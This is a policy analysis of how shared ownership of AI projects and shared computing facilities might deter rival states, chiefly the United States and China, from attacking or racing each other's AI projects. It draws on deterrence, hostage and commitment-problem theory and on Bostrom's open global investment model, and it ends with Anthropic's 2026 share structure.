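# Designing shared AI ownership and shared compute to survive crises between rival states

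## What shared ownership and shared compute are meant to prevent

Shared AI ownership and shared compute are proposals for keeping peace between states that compete over artificial intelligence. Under shared ownership, rival states or their investors would own parts of each other's AI projects. Under shared compute, the rivals would run computing facilities together, or at least house their machines at the same site. Most of these proposals focus on the United States and China. Both arrangements are meant to discourage a government from attacking, seizing or racing against the other side's project, because doing so would damage something of its own.

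Compute means the specialised chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier project trains the most capable models of its time. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, and anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. A large data centre takes years to build and is visible in satellite images, so a government can find, guard, tax or bomb it. Weights, however, are a computer file that a thief can copy while the owner keeps using the original, and the owner can never be certain of having recovered every copy.

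### Why a rival's lead is frightening

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is an influential statement of the fear, written by a safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its economic argument is that AI agents turn capital into labour, so a country's strength would come to depend on how good its models are and how many chips it has to run them.

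A military advantage could come in two degrees. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held, say with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could break nuclear deterrence itself, for instance by locating an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers. Such a lead might also open quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. States also have reason to fear a rival's failure, because a rival that lost control of such a system would endanger its neighbours too.

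A government that believes this can race, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The government can also steal its rival's weights, seize any chips on its own soil, or sabotage the rival's AI programme, as the United States seriously considered doing to China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

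In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr argues that the fear of one state suddenly gaining mastery over the rest is exaggerated. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and many of its discoveries to take years to turn into usable advantage. Neither American officials nor Chinese experts, Mazarr adds, seem to expect a single decisive moment. This argument may well be right, though the pace of AI research in 2026 makes it harder to rely on. But Mazarr also grants that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and the case for shared ownership needs only that point, because shared ownership is insurance against a government coming to believe that it is about to lose for good.

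### Deterrence by sabotage, and the alternative

Hendrycks and colleagues respond to the danger with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter a rival's AI project by threatening to cripple it. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither nuclear power dared to strike first because the other could strike back. A state would begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, in which blackmailed insiders tamper with training data or hackers quietly spoil a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missiles, and in the extreme a wider conflict. Defence seems nearly hopeless to them, because burying a data centre would multiply construction times, push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave the project open to hackers and insiders. Each state must therefore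 expect its rivals to disable any project they find intolerable, and should hold back from starting one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this kind of deterrence already exists, without any treaty.

A state that plans to sabotage a rival's AI projects may misjudge when to strike. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead. The United States then sabotages a harmless project and invites retaliation. A state can just as easily miss a real advance. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US policymakers with a model that owed much to better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. If each side also suspects that the other will attack on weak evidence, each has a reason to attack first. Mazarr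 doubts the threat itself, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent it.

Mazarr would prefer that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while each disperses and hardens its own facilities. But Mazarr concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. Shared ownership is one attempt to make up for that lack of trust. It is a form of what this report calls entanglement, meaning any arrangement that gives one state something to lose if a rival's AI project is harmed or a shared one breaks up.

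The argument for entanglement runs roughly as follows.

1. Before it harms a rival's project, a government weighs what it would gain against what it would lose.
2. If it holds a stake in that project, meaning a claim on the income, votes or output, then part of the rival's loss is its own loss.
3. The stake also pays if the rival gets ahead, so coming second is less frightening and racing less urgent.
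4. A partner with people on the inside sees more than a spy does, and raises fewer false alarms.

Any of these steps could fail. The second is limited because a government that thinks its survival is in question may give little weight to a stake worth billions. The third looks the most fragile, because the payout falls due when the winner least needs the loser's goodwill. The fourth may never come into play, because not every stake brings access. Still, entanglement has one clear advantage over MAIM, which is that if it works, nobody has to judge correctly, under pressure and with poor intelligence, that the time has come to attack.

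### Income, decision and possession

The word "ownership" covers three things that a crisis can separate: the right to income, the right to decide, and physical possession. Suppose a foreign government's investment fund buys 10% of an AI company whose legal seat, staff and chips are all in one country, the host state.

The fund has a right to income and receives a tenth of any dividend the company pays. It also has a right to take part in decisions. It can speak at the shareholders' meeting, but it has only a tenth of the votes and can be outvoted. It does not possess the chips, which are in a fenced site in the host state, run on that state's electricity, and are operated by engineers whom its police can arrest.

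In quiet times this matters little, because the fund receives its dividends and its votes count. But both rights depend on courts, banks and company officers honouring them, and in this example all of those people live under the host's law. If the host orders them to stop, the fund loses its dividends and votes while the chips keep running, and its shares give it no way to shut the chips down. The value of "ownership" as reassurance to a rival therefore depends on whether the rival would get dividends, votes or control of the chips, and on who could take that away.

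More than one party can possess a model's weights, because the file can be copied. An engineer who steals a copy possesses the model without owning any of it. A partner that holds a usable copy, and has enough compute at home to run it, has much less to fear from seizure than a shareholder does, but also much less to lose by leaving the partnership.

### What counts as a crisis, and what can go wrong in one

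Governments keep most of their agreements with rivals because they want to make more in the future and know that the other side can respond to a breach with lawsuits, tariffs or sanctions. In this report, a crisis is a period when a government expects to gain a lot from breaking an agreement and expects others to have little time to punish it.

Both halves of the definition are needed. A tariff war can involve enormous sums and still not be a crisis in this sense, because each side has years to retaliate. Advanced AI could supply both halves at once. If a project were about to squeeze ten years of progress into one, a shareholder who won damages after several years of arbitration would collect them in a much-changed world, perhaps from a state that no one could still force to pay. A war scare could have the same effect without a breakthrough in AI. Whether a situation counts as a crisis depends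 on what the government expects, even if that expectation is wrong.

Shared arrangements can fail in such a period in three ways, and the investment fund's position illustrates each of them.

**The host seizes the stake.** Expropriation is when a government seizes or cancels property or shares, either openly or through rules that destroy their value. The host might nationalise the company outright, or it might leave the fund's name on the share register but forbid payments to foreigners, which would have much the same effect.

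**A partner uses the arrangement to coerce.** The fund's government may also supply the company's spare parts or have to approve its large training runs. It can then threaten to withhold the parts or approval until the host gives way on something unrelated, such as a tariff or a disputed island. It can do this without breaking any agreement. The host can likewise threaten the fund's shares. This is a problem for the whole idea of entanglement, which relies on each side having something to lose and so gives others something to threaten.

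**An outsider attacks the asset.** A state or armed group with no stake in the project loses nothing by destroying it, so the partners' balance of interests does not restrain such an attacker. A shared site may even be a more tempting target, because one strike would hurt two enemies. The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf show that the danger is real.

A remedy for one failure can make another more likely. Moving the chips to a third country stops the first host from seizing them, but it creates a new host and perhaps puts the chips within range of someone else's missiles. Giving the foreign partner a switch to turn the chips off makes seizing them less attractive, but it also gives the partner a new means of blackmail. Spreading the chips over ten sites makes them harder to destroy, but it may increase the number of governments that could seize some of them. A design meant to prevent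 seizure, destruction or blackmail therefore needs checking against the other two.

### Where the United States and China stand in December 2026

During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to the United States that September produced the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication,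 prevention* (2026).

The channel still lacked detail two months later. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. Before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A working channel could still help with the false alarms that are a problem for MAIM, but it would not give either side anything to lose.

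Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Joint institutions would go further than this agreement, and Washington has been discouraging about them. In September Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan).

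The two countries are moving apart on compute. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a US rule took effect that is meant to stop Chinese users from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued the rule but says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying the covered chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US export rules, counted across linked sites. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, based on their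 published speed, and far below what a frontier project needs.

The rule also applies to existing arrangements. Data centres that already provided that much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", and a later change of use can trigger the requirement even for someone who was not involved in the original sale. Washington is therefore exercising a right to decide over chips that it may neither own nor possess. Morrison Foerster also list new licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. One might have picked some of these countries as neutral ground, but Washington is pressing its partners to choose sides.

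So any large joint US–Chinese computing site, in any country, would need American permission if it used these chips to serve Chinese companies. It could use Chinese chips instead, but Bessent said those are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne. As of early December, neither government has announced a jointly owned frontier project or a shared computing site. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where unresolved issues include import duties and the future of a tariff truce.

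## When a stake or a hostage makes a promise believable

If the United States and China owned parts of each other's AI projects, each would have to trust the other not to attack the project it partly owned abroad and to keep honouring the foreign stake in its project at home. No court could force either government to keep these promises. Economists and political scientists have long studied how to make such promises believable, and their main answer is that whoever makes the promise should stand to lose something by breaking it.

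### Promises without a court

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling discusses why textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because others would have little reason to trust its promises. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his victim has a similar problem. The victim would gladly promise not to identify him, but would have no reason to keep quiet once free. Schelling suggests that the victim could do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then use it as blackmail. Giving the kidnapper this threat may be the only way for the victim to get released.

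When the law cannot enforce a promise, the parties can change what they will later want to do. Schelling mentions competing companies that exchange shares, which is close to the idea behind shared AI ownership. He also describes two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes and may have to ruin it to make the agreement hold. Ruining the island is sturdier than exchanging shares, because the island stays ruined even if one country changes its mind, while shares only change what a government would lose by doing so.

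Hostages work in the same way as the shares. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes the nuclear balance of terror as a modern version of the old exchange of hostages between rulers. Each superpower could kill the other's population, so each side's people were in effect hostages while still living at home. He imagines sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, which would make an American first strike almost unthinkable. But he doubts that the Russians could be quite sure of this, since neither side can see how much the other values the hostages it has given. For example, a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he cares about her.

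The loss also has to be large enough. In one of Schelling's games, a player's commitment works only if breaking it carries a penalty greater than 2 units. If the penalty is smaller, the opponent expects the player to break the commitment anyway, and the player has only imposed a loss on himself.

Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* recounts how King Stephen of England called off his army on condition that John Marshal hand over his second son, William, as security for an agreement to surrender. John used the time to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had William's brother, and the hammer and anvil with which to forge more sons. The threat failed partly because, in Friedman's view, Stephen had overestimated what the boy was worth to his father, and partly because Stephen was not willing to kill a child.

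### Why the holder should not want the hostage

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson applies the idea of hostages to ordinary business. He considers a supplier who must invest in equipment useful for only one buyer's order. If the buyer cancels, the supplier is left with the equipment.

To illustrate his model with invented numbers, suppose the equipment costs 10 and making the product costs a further 30. The buyer will learn only later what the product is worth to it, and any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier must charge 50 to break even, because only completed orders help pay for the equipment. Now suppose the buyer posts a bond of 10 as a hostage, which the supplier collects if the buyer cancels. The price falls to 40, which gives the buyer a selfish reason to offer the bond. The buyer also becomes more reliable,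 because it now takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than 30 to it, rather than more than 50.

Williamson sees a danger in using money as a bond, even though its equal value to both sides seems to favour it. A supplier who would enjoy keeping the bond has a reason to provoke a cancellation, or to find a technicality that counts as one. It might also falsely claim to have bought equipment. A good hostage is therefore something the giver values highly but the holder has little use for. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally and has to send one away as a hostage should send the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

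This safety raises the supplier's price. If the supplier in the example has no use for the hostage, it gets no compensation when the buyer cancels, so it has to charge about 45.5 rather than 40. Companies may reasonably prefer the bond, because a judge or arbitrator can often decide who broke the contract. Rival governments have no such judge, so the risk that the holder will invent a breach matters more to them than compensation.

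One reader rejected the argument in a 2016 note on the website edegan.com. Once a promise has been broken, the reader objected, the holder will harm or return the hostage depending on which is then in the holder's interest, and everyone can foresee the choice. The objection is fair in the case of King Stephen, who did not want to carry out his threat. It has less force against a stake in a project that the stake's owner is tempted to bomb, because the bombing itself destroys the stake and nobody has to decide afterwards whether to punish the owner. But the objection applies fully to whether the host will keep honouring the stake in the meantime.

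Williamson also considers arrangements in which each company invests in equipment that pays off only if the two keep trading. Each company keeps its own equipment throughout, even if trade stops, so neither can seize the other's hostage.

### When a part-owner holds back from attacking

These ideas can be put into a rough condition for when a government will leave a rival's project alone if it owns part of it. Let A be what the government expects to gain by crippling the project, including anything it would save by no longer having to race. Let C be its costs apart from the stake, such as retaliation and sanctions. S is the value of its stake if the host honours it, and h is the probability, in the government's own judgement, that the host will. Finally, k is the share of the stake that an attack would destroy. The government holds back when

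C + k·h·S > A.

Suppose, for illustration, that A = 100, C = 40, S = 120 and k = 0.9. If the government thinks there is an 80% chance that the host will honour the stake, the left side is 40 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 120 = 126.4, and the government holds back. If it thinks the chance is only 40%, the left side is 83.2, and it attacks. With the same stake and the same threat from the project, the government attacks once its confidence in the host falls below about 56%.

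This is the main reason to doubt schemes that rely on the size of a stake. The stake would have to be about 167 to deter an owner with 40% confidence in the host. If the gain from attacking rose to 200, the original stake would not deter even an owner with complete confidence in the host, because the left side could never exceed 148.

In a crisis, several of these quantities would probably change at once. As a rival's project nears a breakthrough, the gain from stopping it rises. The stake may also become more valuable, since it is a claim on a company about to become enormously productive, but the owner will wonder whether a host with such a lead would still pay. If S rises from 120 to 300 while h falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the stake's expected value drops from 96 to 60 when the temptation to attack is greatest.

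The share destroyed, k, depends on how the developer has built the project. A company with backup copies of its model weights and other chips to run them on would lose less in a missile strike, and so would its foreign shareholders. With k at 0.3 and h still at 0.8, the left side is only 68.8. Backups therefore weaken the restraint a stake provides. They also reduce what an attacker can hope to achieve, so A should fall. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger.

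S must measure the loss to the people who would order the attack, and they may not be the people who own the shares. In the model of domestic politics in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), victory would help the ruling faction stay in power, so that faction may choose war even though a settlement would leave the country as a whole better off. Similarly, a stake that belongs to pensioners and private funds might do little to restrain a leader who expects to gain politically from a successful strike.

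### When the host honours the stake

The owner's confidence, h, is really a guess about another government's incentives. A host honours a foreign stake only while seizing it would cost more than it would gain. If L is what seizure would cost the host, in lost investment, say, or retaliation, and g is the fraction of the stake's value that the host would capture, this means roughly that

L > g·S.

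Medieval rulers had to satisfy a similar condition to attract foreign merchants, whose goods they could always take. According to adambrown.info's *Greif, Milgrom, and Weingast*, a set of notes on research by those three economists, merchant guilds helped by organising their members to stay away from a ruler who had robbed one of them. Robbing a single trader could therefore lose a ruler the business of many. Rulers had reason to encourage guilds, because the threat of a boycott made their own promises of protection believable. The notes add that trade grew after guilds formed, which would be surprising if guilds were simply cartels. Guilds raised L in the condition above, but they could do so only because rulers wanted the merchants to come back.

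An ordinary share does badly on the other side of the inequality. Suppose a host cancels a foreign fund's 10% of an AI company. The remaining shareholders then own the whole company, and the dividends that would have gone abroad stay at home. The host's side gains nearly everything the fund loses, so g is close to 1. In Williamson's terms, the share is the beautiful princess, a hostage that its holder is tempted to keep. Proposals such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, in which investors around the world would own shares in AI companies, have the same weakness unless something else deters seizure.

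A stake must be large enough to restrain its owner but small enough that the host will not seize it, and these two conditions can conflict. In the worked example, even an owner who fully trusts the host needs a stake of about 67 to be deterred from attacking. Suppose that seizure would cost the host 50. If the stake is an ordinary share, the host will honour it only up to a value of 50, so no stake meets both conditions. If the host could capture only a quarter of the stake's value, however, it would honour a stake of up to 200, and one of 120 would be comfortably safe from seizure.

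A designer can therefore try to increase what the host would lose by seizing an asset or reduce what it would gain. The second approach favours assets that lose most of their value when seized, such as encrypted model weights that a thief cannot run. It also depends less on foreign governments being able and willing to punish the host.

### What if one side is about to become much stronger?

So far the balance of power between owner and host has stayed the same. The most serious objection to shared ownership is that advanced AI might quickly change it.

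*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) argues that because war is costly, there is almost always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it because each has private information about its own strength and a motive to exaggerate, or because they may be unable to commit themselves to keeping it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes how the second problem can lead to war. A rising state would like to guarantee that it will not exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But both know that the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may attack while it still can.

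Powell makes this argument precise. Two states divide a benefit every year, and one of them is weak now but about to become strong. To prevent an attack, the rising state has to offer its rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting today. It can offer all of this year's benefit and promise shares of later years' benefits, but the rival will believe those promises only up to a limit. Once strong, the rising state could win a certain share by fighting, so it will never accept less than that. If this year's benefit plus the believable promises is worth less than what the rival could win by fighting now, the rival attacks.

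In the simplest version, suppose fighting destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ. If both governments care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to attack when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, any shift in power of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If war would destroy 40%, the shift has to exceed about 67 points, and if it would destroy half, no shift is large enough. Entanglement can therefore help even when power is changing, because joint projects add to what a war would destroy. But the effect is limited. Even a stake worth billions would only slightly raise the share that war would destroy, and it adds nothing if the declining state expects its rival to cancel it anyway.

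The same shift makes the host's condition harder to meet. A host that has pulled far ahead has less to fear from sanctions and needs foreign money less, so L falls. The foreign owner can foresee this years in advance and will lower h today. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that such commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

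Better information would not remove the problem, since both sides in Powell's model already know everything relevant. It might even make things worse. Powell's example is Britain, which became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Inside access to a shared project can calm false fears, but it might also reveal that the partner really is a few months from a decisive lead.

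Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out in *The Armed Peace* that this theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem that caused it. This matters in practice for AI because a country whose data centre has been wrecked still has its researchers and ideas, and can build another one. If an attack would delay the shift by only a year or two, it is worth less to the declining state than the simple model implies, though a panicked government may not reason that way.

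### Three replies, and how they fare if AI moves fast

One reply is to act before the shift. Schelling notes that a nation close to an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon may have reason to renounce it, if it can find a way, to head off a desperate strike by its enemy. Rivals could also bind themselves while neither knows who will come out ahead, since each can then imagine losing and each has enough power to insist on protection. Like the ruined island, the best arrangements to make at that stage would keep working without anyone's continued goodwill.

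If AI systems made a decade of progress in a year, governments might have only a few months' warning, and they rarely set up anything complicated that quickly. Even the US–Chinese incident channel still lacked basic details after two months. So this reply works only if governments act well before they feel any urgency. They must also be careful about what they hand over. Powell discusses bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Conceding them weakens a state in later negotiations. Advanced chips and model weights are also sources of power, and giving a rival too much of them could cause the shift in power that the agreement was meant to make safe.

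Another reply is to provide benefits early and in instalments. Schelling imagines two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If one pays first, the other is tempted to cheat. If they divide the money into many small contributions and take turns, neither risks more than one small contribution at a time, and both can see that continuing is worth more than cheating once. A foreign owner could likewise receive income or computing time every month, rather than having to trust the host to make one huge payout after it has won.

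Paying owners early is sensible, but once an owner has received money, it can no longer lose that money by attacking. If the host in the worked example has paid out 70 of the 120, the remaining stake is 50. Even with h at 0.8, the left side of the owner's condition is then only 76, and it attacks. Early payments help only if they also reduce what the owner would gain from an attack. Cash probably does little to reduce that gain. Computing time or access to the latest models might do more, because an owner that can keep up has less reason to fear the leader. If such benefits brought A down from 100 to 70, the same owner would hold back.

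Rapid AI progress also makes it harder to keep the peace through a series of payments. Powell, drawing on earlier work by Fearon, explains that a series of concessions can keep the peace indefinitely as long as each one changes the balance of power only slightly. The series can break down if a single step changes it a lot. If research moved at ten times its normal pace, each quarter would bring two and a half years of ordinary progress, and a good deal could change between quarterly payments. Monthly or weekly payments would be better, but no schedule helps much if the decisive advance comes all at once.

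The remaining reply is for the weaker side to hold something the stronger side still needs. The merchants restrained medieval rulers this way, and it avoids the problem of early payment because the stronger side's need lasts as long as the relationship. But it works only if the need outlasts the shift. An AI system that could do the work of the best engineers might quickly find substitutes for many imports, but it could not instantly build the factories to make them. A country that controls machines or materials that take years to replace could therefore keep some hold over a rival that is far ahead in software. Stockpiles would weaken that hold. If the leader has two years of supplies and expects to be unassailable in one, a threat to cut it off would have little effect.

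This last response seems the most likely to keep working through a fast transition, at least while physical production is slower than research. It also gives the weaker side a means of coercion, because a supplier that can stop deliveries to punish a seizure can threaten to stop them over anything else.

### Tests for a proposed design

Anyone proposing a form of shared ownership or shared compute should be able to answer five questions about it.

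1. **Is it worth enough to its giver?** The people who could order an attack or a seizure must care about the loss, and the other side must be able to see that they care.
2. **Is it useless to its holder?** The less the holder would gain by keeping the asset, the less the giver has to rely on courts or sanctions to protect it.
3. **Would its giver lose it only by breaking the promise?** A government that expects to lose its stake anyway, through an accident or a false accusation, has less reason to behave well.
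4. **Would it survive a change in power?** The asset must still restrain the stronger side after that side has pulled ahead, and not just on the day both sides sign.
5. **What would stop an outsider?** For an attacker with no stake, the condition for holding back shrinks to C > A, so only defences, distance or the fear of retaliation can protect the project.

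## Shares in AI companies: income, votes and protection from seizure

The simplest stake one country can take in another's AI project is an ordinary share, because the companies, stock exchanges and courts that shares depend on already exist. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) is the fullest proposal for using shares this way. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do.

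### A company that rivals can buy into

Under open global investment, one or more companies develop AGI, people and governments around the world buy shares in them, and the host state regulates the companies but promises not to seize them. Bostrom describes this as roughly the status quo with improvements. He offers it for comparison with other options and is not strongly convinced that it is the best.

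His main example is a single American company, "AGI Corp", whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of strategic rivals, may buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities with a mission to benefit humanity would also hold a significant portion. Cooperating governments could help AGI Corp stay ahead by subsidising it or making it harder for competitors to get advanced chips. The US government would keep its power to block unsafe products and halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. In another version, several companies compete, and a cautious investor can buy shares in all of them.

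A company can separate profit from votes by issuing different classes of share. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world might buy Class A, while only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy Classes B and C. Founders might also receive Class C shares. He adds that the US government could offer other countries the right to buy Class C in exchange for concessions, such as joining its export controls.

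Suppose AGI Corp has 900 million Class A shares, 90 million Class B and 10 million Class C, all with the same claim on profits. The Class C holders own 1% of the company but, under these voting ratios, cast about 85% of the votes. A rival government with 200 million Class A shares owns 20% of the company but casts 1.7% of the votes. A 20% limit is therefore a poor guide to influence unless it specifies whether it applies to shares or votes.

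### Why shares might restrain a rival

Bostrom starts from the claim that property law is better tested than any institution governments might invent for AGI. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts. Agreements between governments have less protection. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would keep cooperating fully on atomic energy after the Second World War. But in 1946 Congress cut Britain off with the McMahon Act, and Britain had to recreate the technology at great expense.

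The next premise is that investors will defend what they own. If politicians, financiers and other influential people hold AGI Corp shares, they have a personal reason to oppose a seizure, which could also undermine the property rights that protect the rest of their wealth. Bostrom compares this with multinationals that bring in prominent local business families as co-investors when they build in countries with unreliable courts.

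The last premise is the general argument for entanglement, that a rival with a stake has less reason to race or sabotage. Voting shares would also give the rival some say in how AGI Corp develops the technology.

The legal premise is sound for quiet times. The premise about investors is a good argument against nationalising the whole company, but a much weaker one against cancelling only the foreigners' shares, because cancelling ordinary shares enriches the remaining owners. If foreigners lost a 20% holding in AGI Corp, each American shareholder's stake would grow by a quarter. The local families protect a multinational because they would lose money alongside it. American investors would lose alongside foreign ones only if the government took everybody's shares, if the seizure set off a market sell-off, or if other countries retaliated against American property.

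Bostrom writes that shares are at present "certainly not enough to make U.S. rivals abandon their own AGI efforts", though they might make those efforts somewhat smaller or less urgent. He grants that China might pursue its own AGI even if it had invested heavily in American companies and was reasonably confident that the U.S. government would respect those investments. The United States might refuse to sell its best systems abroad because of their military uses, and a large enough gap in economic growth would become a gap in military power. A rival would have even more reason to race, he adds, against a closed government project or a privately held company.

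He can imagine two situations in which shares might be enough to persuade a rival to stop racing. One is overwhelming evidence that a race would probably end in disaster for everyone, and the other is an American lead so large that competing is futile. In both, the rival already has a strong reason to stop, and the shares make stopping easier to accept, which could still matter to a leader who has to explain the decision at home.

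Bostrom thinks a visible shareholding with a rising price would be more reassuring than the prospect of vast future wealth from a tiny stake. If AGI makes its owners unimaginably rich, he observes, the difference between owning 1,000 galaxies and owning 10 solar systems hardly matters for most personal needs. But he doubts that such scenarios would seem realistic enough to comfort anyone beforehand, and many people and states care about their relative position. He is probably right about finance ministries, but a defence ministry that fears losing its nuclear deterrent has no obvious reason to find a share price reassuring.

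### What a host could undo in a week

Bostrom lists several protections for investors in an AGI company, because a successful one would be very tempting to seize. Most would slow a government that had to follow normal procedures, but a government that believed it had a week to act would be harder to slow.

When AGI Corp is founded, officials could promise to respect its property, and they could repeat the promise from time to time. But a president could withdraw it in a single speech. That would damage the government's reputation, which matters less to a government that expects to become far stronger than everyone else.

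**Lobbying.** American defence contractors protect themselves by hiring former officials and spreading factories across politically important districts. Bostrom suspects that AGI companies will find this harder, because they will employ few people for their size and may be blamed for mass unemployment. Lobbying also works best on legislation, which usually takes months. An emergency order needs only the president and a few advisers, and the company might not learn of it before the public does.

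**Treaties and courts.** Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and foreign investors would have no remedy under the treaty in American courts. A president who wanted to act quickly could bypass Congress by declaring an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and freezing foreign-owned property. The owner of a frozen share keeps legal title but cannot vote it, sell it or collect dividends. Bostrom acknowledges such freezes and notes that courts have often reviewed them, or that owners have received compensation later.

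Compensation for a seizure can take a long time. In 1876–77 the US military seized the Black Hills of South Dakota, which a treaty had guaranteed to the Sioux less than a decade earlier. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal in 1980 and awarded $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

**Overseas holding companies.** Oil and mining companies sometimes own their assets through companies in safer countries, and AGI Corp could do the same with some of its intellectual property. The foreign company would then have grounds to sue over a seizure, and foreign courts might block some of AGI Corp's sales abroad. But this would not change who can run the model. If the engineers and a copy of the weights are in the United States, the government can order the engineers to keep working and, on the same day, forbid payments to the overseas owner.

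The host could split elite investors by freezing only the rival's shares and sparing those of its allies. American investors might object to the precedent, but few would want to be seen defending an enemy's dividends during a war scare.

Bostrom would also spread data centres and model weights across several countries, and perhaps let a group of countries switch off the company's chips remotely. Those two measures depend on physical control. All the others depend on American officials, courts or investors restraining the American government, and a rival government's security would depend on their doing so quickly.

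### The first frontier listing

In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). No company whose core business is building the most advanced AI models had listed before, so the sale helps show how close the current system is to open global investment.

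Anthropic separates profit from votes more completely than Bostrom's illustration does. The table combines details from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
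| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company | Elects a majority of the board | No |

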